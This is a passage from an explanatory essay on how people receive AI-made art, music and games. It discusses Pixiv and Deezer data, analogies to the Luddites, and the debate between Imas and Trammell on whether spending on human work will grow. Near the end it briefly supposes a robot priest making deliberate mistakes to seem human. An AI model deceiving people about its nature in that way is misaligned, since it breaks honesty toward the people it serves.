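Simple crowding could therefore account for more than half of the fall. The rest might have occurred because viewers liked the AI pictures, or because AI users posted mostly in the areas where viewers were busiest. If some viewers tired of AI illustrations and turned to comics, bookmarks for comics would have risen, making the fall for illustrations look larger than it was. The bookmark result is also less reliable than the one for uploads, because bookmarks for the two groups had already diverged in the two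 months before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute this divergence partly to an unusually large comics fair that August.

The researchers found stronger evidence of competition by comparing series. They divided the monthly number of AI illustrations in each series by its number of illustrations before the launch. Where this ratio was 0.1 higher, bookmarks fell by about 11% more and uploads by about 1.4% more. The link with bookmarks was very unlikely to be chance, but the link with uploads was less certain (p = 0.075). If illustrators had cut their uploads only out of anger or fear that companies would train AI on their pictures, there would be less reason to expect larger falls in the series where AI users were most active.

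Artists who faced the most competition from AI also changed what they posted. The most exposed 15% of illustrators reduced their use of the descriptive tags that AI users favoured, from about 20% to 18%. Illustrators who drew heavily affected series began to draw characters from more series. English lace dealers had done something similar in the 1850s.

Pixiv displays an AI flag on each AI-generated post, so viewers could see what they were bookmarking. Among illustrations less than about three months old, those made by AI averaged 63 bookmarks a month, 16% fewer than the 75 for the others. All were posted by established artists, but the two sets differ in their makers and dates, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much viewers prefer human work. Still, viewers bookmarked labelled AI pictures nearly as often as human ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to accept AI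 art.

Bookmarking is free, so bookmarks don't show what people would buy. The percentages also cover only the first six months of competition from AI, ending in March 2023, and may be a poor guide to the present. Newer generators are much better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists may have less protection now than they had then. Pixiv also changed its rules in May 2023, restricting large-scale uploads and changing how viewers could filter AI pictures.

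People who buy pictures seem to have been even more willing to take AI ones. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Goldberg and Lam looked at an image marketplace. After AI images entered the market, the total number of images for sale rose sharply, while the number of human-made images fell sharply. Customers chose AI images over human-made ones, and the market grew. This is better evidence of acceptance than bookmarks because the customers were spending money. But many people who buy images online need them to illustrate a website or an advertisement. The poster experiments suggest that people care less about human work in pictures with a practical use, so the result may not apply to pictures that people hang at home.

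### Labels and filters

Pixiv requires artists to declare whether a post is AI-generated. It checks their answers with its own software, and members report suspicious pictures, such as one of a character with six fingers. When Kim and colleagues collected the data again five months later, the labels had rarely changed, but this doesn't show how many AI pictures had escaped detection. Visible errors such as extra fingers also become less useful for identifying AI pictures as generators improve.

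Deezer uses software to detect AI-generated music, so it does not rely on uploaders to declare it. The software recognises signs that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound, and the service has tagged more than 14 million albums since June 2025. It can do this only for fully AI-generated tracks. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that tracks made with some AI assistance are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. For now, Deezer would need musicians' cooperation to label both kinds of track, as 80% of people want.

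An honest musician might also be unsure what to declare. The label "AI-assisted" might cover both a musician who used AI to remove background noise from a recording and one who typed a sentence and uploaded the resulting song. Listeners who object only to generated songs could then avoid music they would have accepted. If the label applied only to fully AI-generated tracks, an uploader might get around it by adding a few seconds of human singing.

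In December 2026, Deezer plans to introduce a switch that removes fully AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from search results. For the first time, its subscribers will be able to refuse all AI music at no cost and without checking each song. In the survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter it out. A much smaller share may use the switch, partly because people don't always do what they say, and partly because Deezer already keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. A subscriber who dislikes AI tracks but rarely searches for unfamiliar music would notice almost no difference.

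## Two forecasts drawn from this history

AI-made songs, pictures and games have been on the market for only a few years, so writers often base predictions about their public reception on the history of older machines. One common forecast is that opposition to AI will fail, as opposition to textile machines did. Another is that people will spend more on human work as machines make them richer. Both could be true, since the first is about whether opponents can stop a technology and the second is about what buyers do with the money it saves them.

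### Why a backlash might fail

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* starts well before the Luddites. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on an island near Venice, appealed to the city's ruler, the Doge, against the new printing presses. He complained that cheap books let young girls learn sin from Ovid, and that printers were taking scribes' livelihoods. The Doge ignored him. Few Venetians copied manuscripts for money, but everyone who could read stood to gain from cheaper books.

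The essay's explanation of the Luddites' defeat is similar. As many as a million people worked in British textiles, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites. Most of the population could look forward to cheaper goods without losing a trade. The workers who lost theirs had little say in Parliament, and their outside support came mostly from Romantic poets. AI may follow the same pattern. A legal AI that leaves less work for junior lawyers also lowers fees for everybody who needs a lawyer.

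The count of Luddites seems low, since one crowd at Stockport in 1812 had more than 3,000 people. A bigger problem is that the government, not the winners, decided the outcome. It had soldiers and was willing to hang Luddites. Few people could vote in 1812, and buyers of stockings and calico took no part in the dispute. The Luddites' defeat is therefore weak evidence about a country where both the winners and the losers can vote.

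The winners from a new technology can also outnumber the losers and still be defeated politically. Suppose that AI costs a million workers £10,000 a year each and saves 50 million other people £300 a year each. The savings total £15 billion and the losses £10 billion, but each loser has 33 times as much at stake as each winner, and so has much more reason to strike, lobby or change their vote over it. The American musicians who stopped making records in 1942 were a tiny minority of the population, but they won a fund that record buyers ended up paying for.

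Transformer allows for some of this. The essay claims that hardly any group of workers has blocked a technology entirely and in the long run, which leaves room for delays and concessions. The long run can also last decades. Some economic historians call the decades before the 1840s "Engels' Pause", after Friedrich Engels, because productivity and profits were rising while wages were not. Someone who started work at the beginning of the pause might have been near the end of their working life before pay improved.

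### Chayka's stockings

The journalist Kyle Chayka made a related argument about buyers in *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I*, a 2023 *New Yorker* article reprinted by Portside. He compared the flood of dubious AI content with the badly made stockings of the Luddites' time. Many people had hoped that consumers or the government would reject the stockings, but "social norms adjusted", and the goods and the factory jobs that produced them became a permanent part of life.

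The stockings are a less certain example than this suggests. Hosiers passed cut-ups off as fashioned stockings, so some buyers may never have lowered their standards. And because knitters made both kinds on hand-worked frames, any buyers who did adjust were getting used to poorer quality, not to machines.

AI-made work has also improved since Chayka wrote, and buyers have offered more for games designed by an AI than for games designed by people. If AI work is at least as good as human work, the public can accept it without relaxing its standards. In that case, fine cotton yarn is a closer parallel than cut-ups, because the mule made thread that English hand spinners had struggled to match.

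Chayka does not think the Luddites' defeat was inevitable. He mentions a proposal from the time to tax every yard of machine-made cloth, and thinks regulation could have protected the workers before they turned to breaking frames. India introduced a similar tax in 1953, which raised money for handweavers but did not stop the mills. Whether opponents of AI "fail" therefore depends partly on whether they want to stop it or be compensated for it.

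### More losers, with more influence

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with the Luddites is that AI threatens many more kinds of work than textile machinery did. Transformer lists artists, writers, lawyers, doctors and accountants among those who fear for their livelihoods. People in these professions make up a much larger share of the population than they did in 1812, and they have far more influence over politics and the media than croppers or knitters had.

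Some of that influence is already visible. Nichols reports in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance* that the US senator Bernie Sanders has called for a halt to building data centres, which house AI's computers, to "give democracy a chance to catch up". *We should all be Luddites*, from Brookings, one of Washington's best-known research institutes, presents the Luddites as skilled workers who objected to how owners were using machines.

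Influential supporters do not guarantee success, though. Merchants and manufacturers in Rossendale passed resolutions against power looms, and the looms spread anyway. Professionals are also divided. The partners in a law firm decide whether to buy software, and they may profit from software that leaves their juniors without work.

Wider job losses would weaken the argument in another way, because the winners and the losers would increasingly be the same people. A household gains from AI only if it saves more on what it buys than it loses in pay. For a household that spends all its income, the largest pay cut it can take without being worse off is roughly

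share of spending affected × fall in price.

If AI lowers the price of a quarter of what a household buys by 40%, the household breaks even if its pay falls by 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%. Most people in 1812 did not work in textiles, so they got cheaper cloth without losing pay. If AI cuts pay in most occupations by more than the break-even amount, there will be no large group of winners to outvote the losers, apart from people who don't live on wages.

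Displaced workers may also have fewer jobs to move to. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, point out that the cost of a machine that can do a job limits what an employer will pay a person to do it. In the past, people escaped this limit by moving to work that machines could not yet do. More than 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. If machines could do every kind of work, no such jobs would be left, and wages could fall below the cost of staying alive as the machines got cheaper.

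In the Swing riots, the link between threshing machines and rioting was much weaker near manufacturing towns, where labourers could probably find other work. If AI closes off most other work, it may meet more resistance than the threshing machine did, though we can't infer that the resistance would succeed.

### Imas's relational sector

The second forecast, by the economist Imas, assumes that AI does spread and that machines can produce almost everything at very low cost. He expects spending and jobs to move to what he calls the relational sector, the part of the economy where customers pay partly for a person's involvement. It includes handmade goods and live performance, but also much larger fields such as teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and restaurants.

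The mechanism is easiest to follow with an invented household that spends £80 of its weekly £100 on machine-made goods and the other £20 on human services.

AI halves the price of the machine-made goods. The household can now buy everything it bought before for £60, so its real income has risen even though its pay has not. If the income elasticity of demand is higher for human services than for goods, the household will spend a larger share of the remaining £40 on services than it did of its original budget. Say it spends £25 of the £40 on services and £15 on goods.

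| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on machine-made goods | £80 | £55 |
| Spending on human services | £20 | £45 |
| Quantity of machine-made goods | 100 | 138 |
| Share of spending on human services | 20% | 45% |

The household now buys 38% more machine-made goods but spends less of its budget on them. Similarly, American farming employed about 40% of the workforce in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, though farms produce far more food.

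An effect that economists call Baumol's cost disease could add to the shift. Employers in services that machines cannot speed up still have to pay enough to keep their staff from leaving for other jobs, so these services become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists usually treat this as a problem, but Imas sees it as part of what keeps people employed.

His main historical evidence is a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri of how economies move from farming to manufacturing and then to services. They estimated that rising incomes explain over 75% of the change and changes in relative prices only about a quarter. On this evidence, services grew mainly because people wanted more of them as they got richer.

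The study is good evidence that people buy more services as their incomes rise. It is weaker evidence that buying more services leads to more human work, because its categories do not separate customers who want a person to serve them from customers who only want the job done. Someone who pays an accountant, for example, may care only about the tax return. If software can prepare the return, that spending will not stay in the relational sector just because economists used to count it as a service.

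The same problem affects the figures on rich households. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on things that take a lot of labour to produce. This could mean they like dealing with people, or that the things they want are still hard to automate.

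Imas opens with Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, then reversed course and hired more baristas. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led customers to stay longer. The notes support the argument, but the ceramic cups and better seats would be just as pleasant in an automated café.

### What people paid to have something others could not

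Imas also has to explain why richer people would keep wanting more human work rather than reaching a point where they have enough, as they do with food. He argues that people want what others want and cannot have. Because this desire depends on comparison, it is hard to satisfy permanently.

He tested the idea with the economist Kristóf Madarász. In their model, a buyer's willingness to pay for a thing is

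own liking + α × the most by which any excluded person's liking exceeds it,

where α measures how much the buyer enjoys having what someone else is missing. If nobody excluded wants the thing more than the buyer does, the second part is zero. Suppose a print is worth $4 to a buyer, the keenest person who cannot have it would value it at $8, and α is 0.5. The buyer will then pay up to 4 + 0.5 × (8 − 4), or $6.

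*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports four experiments. In the simplest, 118 people in small groups could bid for a specially designed T-shirt under the same kind of payment rule that Conlon and Schwardmann used for games. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to choose people who would lose the chance to bid. The median bid for the same shirt was $2.50 when everyone could bid and $5 among the remaining bidders when some people were excluded. Because the exclusions were random, bidders could not infer anything about the shirt's quality from them.

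A larger online experiment with 446 people tested whether the unmet desire of others was the cause. Participants bid for a print of a painting, knowing that between one and three others might lose the chance to buy it. When they knew the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, their average bid rose by 68 cents, from $3.67, as the number who might miss out went from one to three. When they knew the others wanted it no more than they did, the number had no detectable effect on their bids.

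In the last experiment, 100 people bid for the print in two situations, one of which would exclude 40 of them at random. The median bid rose from $4 to $6 with exclusion. This is a large increase of 50%, though Imas describes it as nearly a doubling. When others would miss out, 53% of participants bid more and 22% bid less.

These results are good evidence that many people will pay for exclusivity, but they do not show that people will pay for human work, because a factory can make exclusive things too. Imas and Madarász mention limited-edition trainers that cost 800 to 1,000% more than similar versions.

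In Imas's later experiment with Graelin Mandel, exclusivity raised bids about twice as much for human-made art prints as for AI-generated ones. At those rates, a print worth $10 when anyone could buy it would be worth $14.40 as the only copy if a person made it, and $12.10 if an AI did. Imas thinks people assume an AI could always reproduce anything it helped make. Exclusivity still raised bids for the AI prints, though, and a seller who could prove that nobody would ever make another copy might close some of the gap.

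Nursing is very different from art prints. A patient presumably wants a nurse for reasons unrelated to whether other patients go without one. Exclusivity is also an awkward basis for mass employment, because buyers enjoy it only when other people want the thing and can't get it. For most jobs in the relational sector, the forecast depends on buyers having some other reason to prefer a person.

### Other reasons to want a person

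The economist Daniel Susskind suggests three kinds of reason, all of which concern how someone does a task as well as the result. Aesthetic reasons apply when a thing is beautiful partly because a person made it. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling and marvel that a man painted it. A milder form of this feeling may help sell hand-brewed coffee and hand-tailored suits.

Achievement reasons apply when people enjoy watching others test human limits, as in chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs are now far stronger than any person. Kasparov had wondered whether anyone would still sponsor or watch human matches, but by 2022 chess was more popular than it had been for decades. Spectators evidently still wanted to watch humans play, even though computers played better.

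The example of chess is encouraging about whether human work will survive, but less so about how many jobs will. Millions of people can watch the same champion, so even a strong preference for human players supports only a few good incomes.

The desire for empathy could support many more jobs. Software can already recognise emotions well and respond to them, but a dying person may want someone who also feels their suffering, and Susskind thinks no present machine can do that. The same may be true for teachers with difficult pupils, clergy and psychologists. One worker cannot easily do this kind of work for many people at once, so it could employ large numbers.

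Susskind also sees limits to all these preferences. People would probably stop insisting on a human doctor if machines became sufficiently better at diagnosis. Tastes may also change, and people might come to admire a piece of music because a machine wrote it.

He also warns against confusing how people got something with what they wanted from it. Shoppers once dealt with a friendly cashier and taxpayers with a sympathetic accountant, but many of them were happy to switch to self-checkouts and tax software because they only wanted to pay for their shopping and file their returns. This is a serious problem for measuring the relational sector by counting today's jobs, because people can't easily know how much they value the human part until they have a good alternative.

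### Trammell's objection

Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, takes the idea of lasting demand for human work seriously, and shows that even a weak taste for it could in theory be enough. His question is about the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers instead of to the owners of machines, land and other property. In his example, a person's wellbeing is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

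where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, L is the quantity of human work, and e is about 2.718. However much people consume, goods can never contribute more than 10 and human work can never contribute more than 1, so these people care far more about goods.

In a competitive market, a thing's price is proportional to the value of one more unit, which here is 10e^(−K) for goods and e^(−L) for human work. Multiplying each value by the corresponding quantity gives spending. The table keeps L at 1 while K grows because the number of machines can increase but the number of people cannot.

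| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once people have plenty of goods, additional goods are worth almost nothing to them, and the price of goods collapses. Human work is as scarce as ever, so people end up spending nearly all their money on it.

Trammell doubts that this will happen, because inventors keep raising the limit that the formula fixes at 10. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, when people produced horses, cheese and yurts. The economist could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough of these and spend nearly everything on songs. A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on songs, largely because they can now buy cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

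He finds the same pattern in soft drinks. The Coca-Cola Company controls how much Coke it makes, while the supply of other drinks has grown enormously. Yet the original drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, because competitors kept inventing new drinks instead of making more of the old ones. Human work would lose share in the same way, with AI helping to invent the alternatives.

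This is why he thinks the spending of rich people today does little to predict future demand. At any given time, rich people spend a larger share of their money on human work than poor people do. That was probably also true in the Middle Ages, yet most people today, though far richer than their medieval ancestors, don't hire servants and minstrels as medieval lords did. They buy things the lords could not have imagined. Billionaires may likewise be hiring people today because nobody has yet invented what they would rather have. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6%.

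Time also limits demand for human performances, because a concert takes up an evening that a music lover could spend on something else. If machines offer much better ways to spend an evening, people might turn down human performances even when the tickets are free. Trammell admits that chess is a counterexample, since people would rather watch humans play than better computer programs, but he thinks most products keep only a small advantage from being the original.

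Imas replies that performers are the wrong example, because the relational sector also includes education, care and hospitality, which already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He argues that artisans lost their trades when most households were too poor to pay extra for handwork, so their decline is weak evidence of what people will want when goods are very cheap. In a discussion under his essay, he added that today's rich are better evidence than medieval lords, because they can already choose from a huge range of machine-made goods and still spend heavily on people.

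That last point does not fully answer the objection, which is about goods that nobody can choose yet. The reply about the size of the sector is stronger, but the figure of 50 million includes everyone who works in those fields, even those whose customers care little whether a person does the job. In medicine, for example, most nurses might keep their jobs while most of the people who read scans lose theirs.

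The two economists disagree less about the labour share than they seem to. Imas accepts that it may fall, and claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy. Hubmer's research is consistent with both this weaker claim and the objection to it, because the American labour share has fallen even though richer households favour labour-intensive goods. Neither economist can show how far the labour share would fall once machines could do everything people do.

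### Whether both forecasts could be right

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs in which an employer or customer wants a human although a machine could do the work better and more cheaply. Priests and judges are possible examples. They point out that such jobs can survive in large numbers only if people can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human, and can afford one. Even the first condition could fail, since a robot priest might make a few deliberate mistakes to seem human.

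The table sets these conditions beside the other premises of the two forecasts.

| Premise | Opposition to AI fails | Spending on human work rises |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes many goods much cheaper | Needed | Needed |
| Most people keep enough income to benefit | Needed | Needed |
| People who lose work cannot block AI | Needed | Not needed if AI spreads anyway |
| Buyers can tell who did the work | Not needed | Needed |
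| Richer buyers still prefer a person | Not needed | Needed |
| New machine-made goods do not absorb the extra income | Not needed | Needed |

The premises of the two forecasts are compatible. The household in the earlier example accepted every machine-made product on offer and still more than doubled its spending on human services. A successful campaign against AI would make the second forecast less likely, because goods would stay expensive and people would have less money to spare.

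The forecasts also tend to apply to different purchases. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear human premium for computer games, and one seems unlikely for spreadsheets or washing powder. People could buy AI-made versions of all of these and still want a human teacher for their children. The forecasts conflict only if someone extends the first to every role, including the ones where people now value a human most.

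More spending on human work would not necessarily help the people AI displaces. The number of jobs a sector can support is roughly its spending on pay divided by the average wage, so if both double, employment stays the same. Displaced workers may also be unsuited to the jobs available, as an illustrator might be to nursing. In the 1830s, many hand spinners had no regular work even though their country was buying more cloth than ever.

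A widespread loss of income is the biggest threat to both forecasts. If AI removes most people's wages and nothing replaces them, cheap goods will no longer make most people content, and few will be able to afford a tutor or a handmade coat. A few very rich owners could not replace all the lost customers, because they have limited time to be taught, fed and entertained.

However, Korinek and Juelfs argue that if labour loses its value, people could live on benefits or income from owning part of the machines instead of wages. Opponents of AI might fail to stop it but win a share of the proceeds, as the musicians did with records. More people could then afford human work, which would make the second forecast more likely.

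Laws could also keep people in some jobs whatever customers prefer, for example by requiring a human judge or doctor to make certain decisions. India similarly reserved some kinds of cloth for handweavers. If governments do the same with AI, economists counting the remaining jobs will need to separate those that customers would pay for from those that the law protects.
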